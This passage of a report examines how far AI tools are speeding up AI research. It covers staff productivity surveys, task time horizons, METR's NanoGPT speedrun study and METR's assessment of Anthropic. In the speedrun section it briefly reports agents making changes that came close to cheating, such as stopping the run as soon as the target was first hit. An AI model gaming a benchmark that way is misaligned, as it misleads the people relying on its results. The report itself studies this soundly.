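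The interviewees expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, because most of what a small experiment requires is someone's time to code it. They were less sure how much researchers can learn from small experiments. One pointed out that learning from human feedback may do nothing for a model the size of GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. The interviewees also disagreed about whether AI could choose experiments much better than people do. One thought good researchers were already near the limit set by noise in the results, while another thought a few experiments produce most of the value and AI might find more of them.

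Both groups were small, and Forethought found its interviewees through its own contacts, whose views it considers typical of people who expect fast progress. The forecasts in the interviews have been only partly accurate. They had the order of automation right, but by October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. That is closer to what the two optimists described than to modest assistance, and more than two years of their five-year period remained.

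OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, although some pretraining specialists had developed solutions jointly with the company's Codex agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents' work can look finished but still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Whether productivity has passed the sceptic's ceiling of 50 per cent depends on how far one trusts the newer surveys.

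### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. When asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast.

Three other questions were about value, which METR defined as what the respondents, their team or its leadership would find valuable. They asked, in substance:

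- how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of the respondent, equally skilled but without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement;
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

The medians for these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. This range reflects differences in the questions' wording, not a margin of error. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they could have produced half of its value that month without AI, but METR found a meaningful gap between the answers to those two questions.

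Speed and value differ largely because people change what they do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a website in 4 hours of a 40-hour week. By hand, the website would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. Her other 36 hours are unchanged, so the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without AI, and she can truthfully report a 3.9-fold speed-up. But she would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website is worth as much to her project as 8 hours of her usual work, the week is worth 44 ordinary hours, and her productivity uplift is 1.1.

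The gap between the two measures was smaller than METR had expected, possibly because some respondents were still thinking of speed when they answered the questions about value.

Respondents answered one of the value questions for three dates. The median estimate of uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5. The 2025 figure is a reason for caution, because developers in METR's first trial expected nearly the same benefit from AI at that time, but the measured effect was a slowdown.

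METR also checked the largest claims, which came from seven people who answered ten or more to at least two of the value questions. It looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

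The respondents are not representative of AI researchers, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, while METR's staff and their contacts responded far more often. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for the known tendency to overestimate such gains, which is the explanation METR leans towards. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

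### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers when it judged that the model could not automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the answers provided little evidence about the risk.

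One problem was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45 per cent. The framing was also a problem, because the introduction told staff that the company would use the survey in "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also considered 16 people a small sample.

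Five of the 16 at first gave an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misread the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that only people whose answers implied more risk had to explain themselves. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and the model's record in public use.

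These flaws would make a model look weaker than it is, whereas people asked how much AI helps them probably overstate it. For the system card, the report released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic informally polled staff on its internal Slack about how much more productive they were than with no AI at all. The geometric mean of the 130 answers was about four times. A geometric mean limits the influence of extreme answers (for 2 and 8 it is 4, while the ordinary average is 5). Anthropic warned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions, particularly since many employees now do different kinds of work than they did with weaker models.

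The company's code records from about the same time suggest a smaller gain, 2.5-fold in Kwa's central estimate. Only 4 of 18 staff thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding software. METR (2026) calls this result useful but hard to turn into a measure of acceleration.

By October, Anthropic employees were reporting a gain of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls and interviews, which METR examined for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express describes this figure as the average among employees who used the company's most capable internal model, and as double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the maximum, and adds that METR treated the polls as very weak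 evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's view that the interviews and surveys are "challenging to interpret" but consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

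### What would you give up to keep it?

For its November 2026 report, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount.

People can answer this question without having to imagine a whole month of work with no AI. Research managers argue over staff and chips all the time, so they have some idea of how much losing a colleague would hurt the team. The question also discourages people from counting work of little value, since few would give up a colleague to keep a tool that mostly builds dashboards. Because the answer is in units the laboratory pays for, the laboratory can compare what the agents are worth with what they cost.

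The headcount answer implies that agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive (1/0.6), since 60 per cent of the team with agents would do as much as the whole team without them. A fourfold uplift would justify giving up 75 per cent of the team, and a twelvefold uplift 92 per cent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff use different models, but the contrast suggests that people give much smaller figures when they have to say what they would give up to keep the agents.

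The compute answer allows a similar estimate. With an elasticity of 1 and a labour weight of a, losing 40 per cent of the people is as bad as losing 30 per cent of the compute if 0.6^a = 0.7^(1 − a), which gives a = 0.41. This lies between METR's range of 0.12 to 0.35 and Greenblatt's 0.55. Either loss then lowers research effort by 19 per cent, so the agents must raise effort about 1.23-fold to compensate. The calculation is rough because the two medians come from separate questions and may not describe the same person's preferences.

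The trades were also hypothetical, and three months is short enough for a team to rely on projects already under way. Some people may refuse on principle to trade away colleagues, which would make the agents look less valuable.

The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep using AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the employer receives most of the benefit and an AI model estimated the salaries. It suggests asking what employers would pay, and actually taking AI away for a month from some randomly chosen respondents, so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

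### From a personal uplift to the pace of progress

Low-value tasks are one reason a large reported uplift can go with a small change in the pace of progress. Another is that people misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI. They have to remember a way of working that many gave up a year or more ago, and the tasks where AI did best probably come to mind first. In a February note, METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical staff were 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats this as a soft upper limit and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower.

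Bottlenecks such as code review and chip supply also limit the speed-up. OpenAI warned in September that, because of such bottlenecks, overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with its figures on agent use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

The next table takes each uplift at face value and allows only for limited compute, again with an elasticity of 1.

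| Uplift and where it comes from | Research effort, labour weighted at one third | Pace of progress, labour weighted at one third | Pace of progress, labour weighted at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (OpenAI, headcount trade) | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 2 (METR's survey, highest median for value) | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 4 (Anthropic, Mythos Preview) | 1.59 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| 12 (Anthropic, October 2026) | 2.29 | 1.54 | 2.23 |

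Anthropic reached a similar result in April. It estimated that the fourfold uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If elasticity is constant and a 40-fold uplift doubles the pace, a fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The other two errors reduce the effect further. Suppose a researcher reports a fourfold gain but is thinking of speed. If value rises less than speed by a factor of 1.5, as it did at the upper end of METR's survey, the gain in value is 2.7-fold. If she also overestimates by a factor of about 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, her true uplift is 1.8-fold. With labour weighted at one third, the pace of progress rises by 9 per cent.

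Personal estimates can also miss part of the gain. AI may enable valuable work that nobody could have done before, which comparing hours does not capture. And if an agent finds an improvement without working for any particular researcher, no one will include it when asked about their own productivity.

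## Tests and forecasts of which research tasks can be automated

Usage records and staff surveys mostly describe people working with AI. A task is automatable only if AI can do it alone at least as well as people, at no greater cost. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may still employ people for automatable tasks because of regulation or slow adoption. Tests of AI working alone therefore measure what a laboratory could automate, and forecasters extrapolate from the results to estimate when AI could do whole research jobs.

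### What makes a task automatable early

AI tends to automate a task early if the task is short, its result is easy to check, there are many examples of it, and it requires little unwritten knowledge.

Reinforcement learning and program searches like AlphaEvolve's both work better when results are easy to check. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers.

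Task length matters because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a ten-step task 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred-step task only 37 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

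The next table applies these conditions to five research tasks. The ratings are rough, and each task has easier and harder versions.

| Task | How to check the result | Time until the result is known | Examples to learn from | Unwritten knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | Compare a sample with trusted labels | Seconds | Millions | Little, except in expert fields |
| Tuning a kernel | Run it, check the output and time it | Minutes | Many, and AI can generate more | Little |
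| Writing routine code | Automatic tests, then review | Minutes to hours | Public code and company records | Some |
| Running experiments | Easy for crashes, hard for subtle errors | Hours to weeks | Company logs | A good deal |
| Choosing what to study | Run the experiments and see what lasts | Months or more | Few | The most |

Running experiments is the most mixed of the five. In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Each guess was easy to check because a job either crashed or kept running. Watching a large training run for early signs of trouble is harder, and Chan and colleagues say it relies on rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions.

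The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* explains why laboratories can train AI for most research tasks but not yet for choosing ideas. Researchers write code, look for bugs and monitor runs at a keyboard, so a laboratory can record what they do and train a model to imitate it. The laboratory can also generate many scored examples of these tasks. But it learns whether a research idea was good only long after someone proposed it, and each idea gives it only one result to learn from.

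The cost of running the models is a smaller obstacle. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for about 3 per cent of what people would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. But the cost of running a model excludes the experiments it runs, which can cost far more.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a success rate of 50 or 80 per cent.

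According to Anthropic, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR updated its chart in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

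Horizons at 80 per cent success are much shorter. Early in 2026, Chan and colleagues put the best model's horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes. If it has doubled every four months since, it was about five hours, an eighth of a working week, when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. This extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks have to be before a researcher can usually rely on the result.

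Estimates of the longest horizons are unreliable because METR had few long tasks. METR says most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which METR said was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Longer estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve and on a handful of results.

Changing the tasks can also change the estimates substantially. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

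The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

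A week-long horizon also seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's records, in which agents completed fewer than half of real two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in research, because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He adds that the horizon on OpenAI's work, measured as the length of task that agents complete with 80 per cent success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

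Part of the gap may come from how the two sources count human time. METR times experts who have little background knowledge of the particular task, according to an account of a METR talk by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers. Suppose a fix takes such an expert ten hours, mostly spent learning how the program works, but takes a colleague who wrote the program only two. METR would count the fix as a ten-hour task, while a company would record it as a two-hour task. This difference cannot explain why the gap has grown, as Naam says it has, unless the kind of work that staff delegate has also changed.

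### The NanoGPT speedrun

A time horizon counts each task as a success or a failure. In research, the size and cost of the improvement an agent finds often matter more. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers train a model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

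To estimate the work behind this progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8 per cent, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates were too low for the six known cases, so METR scaled them up. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed.

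METR then started six runs from the 78th record, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 chips.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains came from lucky timing measurements and disappeared when METR repeated them. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The next table shows the two best, with the horizons they would have if human progress cost less or more than METR thinks.

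| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed speed-up | About 1% | About 1.5% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $160 | $120 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The dollar value of the horizon is therefore weak evidence, but the size of the speed-up does not depend on the assumed human cost. The best agent found about as much speed-up as one or two typical human records, in a project where people had done around $250,000 worth of work.

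The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas were good enough to add to the project, though these accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed gained. He called GPT-5.5's change to how the program loads data the "coolest one", but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. Some changes came close to cheating, such as ending the run as soon as the model first reached the target.

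Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so an agent that used its chips more sparingly would be cheaper. METR does not expect that to raise the maximum speed-up much, because the curves had already flattened. Newer models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. The study tested only agents working alone, but most researchers direct the agents they use.

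### Why the easy gains come first

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), offers an explanation for this pattern. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent works more cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

λ · e^(−h·H − g·G) + (1 − λ) · e^(−h·H)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, H and G are the money spent on people and on agents, and h and g are the rates at which each finds apples. People reduce both terms, but agents reduce only the one on the left.

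Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them five times as fast as people for the same money. The table measures spending in weeks of a researcher's pay, and a researcher finds about 10 per cent of the remaining apples in a week.

| Spending, in weeks of pay | Share found by people alone | Share found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 35% |
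| 8 | 55% | 39% |
| 16 | 80% | 40% |

The lines cross at about 4.4 weeks of pay, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. But the laboratory should switch to people sooner, after spending about two weeks of pay, when another dollar would buy the same number of apples from either. By then the agent has found a quarter of the apples. A researcher would have needed nearly three weeks to find as many, so the agent has saved the laboratory less than one week of pay, much less than its horizon suggests.

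Running the agent for twice as long adds little, because it has already found most of the improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that, on a frontier optimisation problem, the agents of early 2026 can contribute the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work. Each new generation of models can then find more improvements, so research advances in a series of jumps without a lasting increase in pace. If models arrive quickly enough, the jumps may look like steady progress.

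Other examples fit the model. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training code of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, but did not consider them novel research. RE-Bench (2024), by Wijk and colleagues, compared AI agents with 61 experts on seven open-ended research tasks. The agents again did better when time was short, but the experts overtook them when both had more time.

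An agent limited to simple ideas can still be very useful. METR (2026) classified the first 77 speedrun records by how obvious the idea was, and found that shallow and moderate ideas produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, out of a total of 31-fold at that point, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. AI systems are credited in four of the records. None of those four used a deep idea, but they resembled recent human records. One of the systems discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had overlooked for months.

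Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out an important possibility, that a deep human discovery can create new easy improvements, as when a new training method needs all its settings tuned again. If that happened, agents would have work for as long as people kept having ideas. The gain also depends on which part of AI development the agents work on. Cunningham and Shetty expect few easy improvements in pretraining, where a proper test takes a long and expensive run, and more in designing prompts and the software around a finished model.

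### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's own test of training code produced a much stronger result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

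Different starting points, as well as different models, help explain the gap between the 52-fold figure and the 1.5 per cent from the speedrun. Anthropic's program evidently had much room for improvement, whereas the speedrun agents started after 78 rounds of human and AI work. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, and considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative.

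If a person kept improving the program at the same proportional rate, a 52-fold improvement would take 2.85 times as long as a fourfold one, or 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take longer, because progress would slow as the easy changes ran out. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can do several days' optimisation of neglected code, but poor evidence about code that specialists have already tuned.

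Anthropic also reports that Claude agents carried out a complete research project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored about 23 per cent in a week. The agents scored 97 per cent over 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

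### Choosing the next step

To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

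Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. If the rates from these two sets of moments applied to all decisions, a model would beat the researcher more often than not only if the researcher chose badly at least 68 per cent of the time. It would be more practical to let the model raise objections, provided that the researcher could tell the good ones from the bad.

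METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the tests. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The agents can still be useful despite their weak judgement. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that laboratories can gain a lot by automating the work between a researcher's idea and its result, so that she learns sooner whether the idea was right. An agent that could do all of this work but never choose a topic would still fail every test of independent research.

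### Forecasts and their definitions

Many forecasts extend the time-horizon trend. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The next table shows how the date at which AI could do a task that takes a person a year (2,000 hours) depends on the success rate required and the doubling time. It assumes that the horizon in September 2026 is 40 hours at 50 per cent success or five hours at 80 per cent, and that it doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest update, or every seven months, as in the older trend.

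| Success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| 80% | April 2029 | September 2031 |

The trend behind these dates comes mainly from tasks that a computer can score, so none of the dates is a forecast of automated research. Forecasters also predict different events.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI project. Its 2025 model put the forecast date three to five years later than before. METR's simplified version of the model gives about 2032 for a broader event, the automation of 99 per cent of AI research. An automated coder could arrive well before that, because people might still choose and interpret the experiments.

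OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a company goal rather than a neutral estimate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expects to meet it, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that such a system was "a few years away", as Chan and colleagues report. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Such an intern does not have to choose what to study, so reaching that goal is weak evidence of how close OpenAI is to an automated researcher.

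Other forecasts cover how much AI will speed up progress rather than which tasks it can do. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. A laboratory with an automated coder might not speed up this much if it had too few chips for experiments.

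Some people have revised their views since October. Zvi writes that METR's November report on Anthropic, which found signs that the pace had doubled, moved many readers towards earlier dates. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. Naam drew the opposite lesson, also in November, from OpenAI's and Google's records. Zvi's argument starts from the capabilities of Anthropic's newest models, including unreleased ones, while Naam's starts from the tasks that agents complete at work.

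## Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

Zvi and Naam could disagree so sharply because a change in the overall pace is hard to detect and even harder to explain. An analyst has to find a change in the trend of model capabilities, subtract what compute, staff and new training methods would have produced without AI tools, and then estimate how much of the rest came from the tools.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index and now gain 21, while its training compute used to grow fourfold a year and now grows fivefold. Cunningham and colleagues convert each tenfold increase in compute to 15 points. At that rate, compute used to add 9 points a year and now adds 10.5, which explains 1.5 of the 7 extra points. If faster hiring and a new training method explain another 2, AI tools could explain the remaining 3.5.

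That remainder also includes the effect of every unmeasured cause, such as a lucky discovery, but it leaves out anything the tools did to keep progress from slowing. Ideas become harder to find, and laboratories have roughly tripled their research effort every year while the trend stayed steady. AI can therefore make a real contribution without visibly changing the trend.

### The faster trend since 2024

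The clearest acceleration in the public data happened more than two years ago. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to grow 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI estimated the later rate at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October 2024.

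In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three. It compared how well a straight line and a curve predicted data not used in the fit, because a curve that can bend will always match the data it is fitted to at least as closely as a straight line.

This is weak evidence that AI tools sped up progress, because the change came at about the same time as the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers the driver of the acceleration. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The coding assistants of the time were also too weak to explain the change. Cui and colleagues measured a 26 per cent gain in pull requests from Copilot. If Copilot had raised every researcher's productivity by that much, overall progress would have been about 3 per cent faster, assuming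 a labour weight of one third and an elasticity of substitution of 1.

Since then the public trend has been nearly straight. Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's trend is 16.4 points a year, which closely matches Epoch AI's scores of 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. Over the same two years, coding assistants developed into agents that write most of Anthropic's code. If these tools had doubled the pace of the whole industry, the best public score should now be rising by nearly 30 points a year.

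Public scores leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. But a constant delay between internal use and release would not hide an acceleration, because it shifts every point on the chart by the same number of months and leaves the slope unchanged. The public trend is misleading only if the delay has grown or if companies never release their best models.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

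From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and they published their assessment on 5 November. According to the passages that Zvi quotes, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models; figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount; and records of code volume and spending on agents. They also met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration.

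Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from these records and from interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR dates each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that models with and without a public release can go on the same timeline. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's simpler statement that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

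METR's overall conclusion also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That earlier period begins at about the time of the bend in Epoch AI's trend, so the doubling is in addition to the faster pace that reasoning models brought.

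METR's team had not expected this result. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, METR reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

### How much depends on unreleased models

Three of the unreleased models finished training during METR's investigation or shortly before it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames and dates as Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher, which METR attributes to the newer models, according to Infobae.

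They also help distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. Zvi concedes that, from released models alone, one can argue that Claude Mythos brought a one-off jump and the rate was otherwise unchanged. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year, and one year it gains 6 more by moving to a larger model size. It gains 20 points that year, 1.4 times its usual gain, and 14 again the next. If later models continue to rise further above the old trend, a single jump no longer explains the data. Brinsa reports that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible. However, there are only three of them, all from one company within about four months, and they probably share many of the same improvements.

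The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. If one model solves 60 per cent of a set of tasks and the next solves 80 per cent, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the additional tasks are, which nobody can measure directly. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

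*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that adding models from other laboratories lowers the figure to 1.4. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be a slow company catching up with its rivals. METR itself lists Anthropic's unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. For example, if Anthropic used to gain 12 points a year and now gains 23, its rate has risen 1.9-fold, but compared with a more typical 14 points a year, the rise would be 1.6-fold.

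| Comparison | Acceleration | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score of any company, before and after April 2024 | 1.9 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Zvi |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Zvi |
| The same, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Brinsa |
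| The same, with models from other laboratories | 1.4 | Lorica |

### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and this is its firmest conclusion about causes. A rough calculation shows why such growth would have been easy to notice. If Anthropic's models used to gain 14 points a year, like the public frontier, then improving 1.9 times as fast means gaining an extra 12.6 points a year. To produce that extra gain, compute would have to grow about 30-fold a year instead of four- or fivefold.

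Other explanations are harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does little fully autonomous work, though there were signs that this would soon change.

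METR tentatively estimates, based on subjective judgement rather than a statistical model, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, 80 per cent of the increase is 0.8 of the old pace, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the true pace is 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the same share gives 1.24 or 2.6 times.

METR believes that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the trend changed, so the change itself is poor evidence for an effect of AI. METR's conclusion holds only if AI became the main cause during 2026. Checking that requires knowing what the other causes were and whether they faded.

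For AI to make overall progress 1.8 times as fast, it would have to make researchers many times more productive. Better methods supply a little over 40 per cent of overall progress, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, research effort must rise about 2.9-fold. With an elasticity of 1 and labour weighted at one third, researchers would have to be 24 times as productive, or seven times with Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55.

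Anthropic's staff reported a personal uplift of about twelvefold, in informal polls that METR considers very weak evidence. Even at face value, that uplift would explain the acceleration only if labour had a weight of at least 0.43. If METR is right to attribute the acceleration to AI, then labour matters more than its share of spending suggests, or AI helps in ways that personal uplift leaves out, such as improving training data or saving experimental compute. Alternatively, the index may exaggerate the acceleration.

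### What Anthropic redacted

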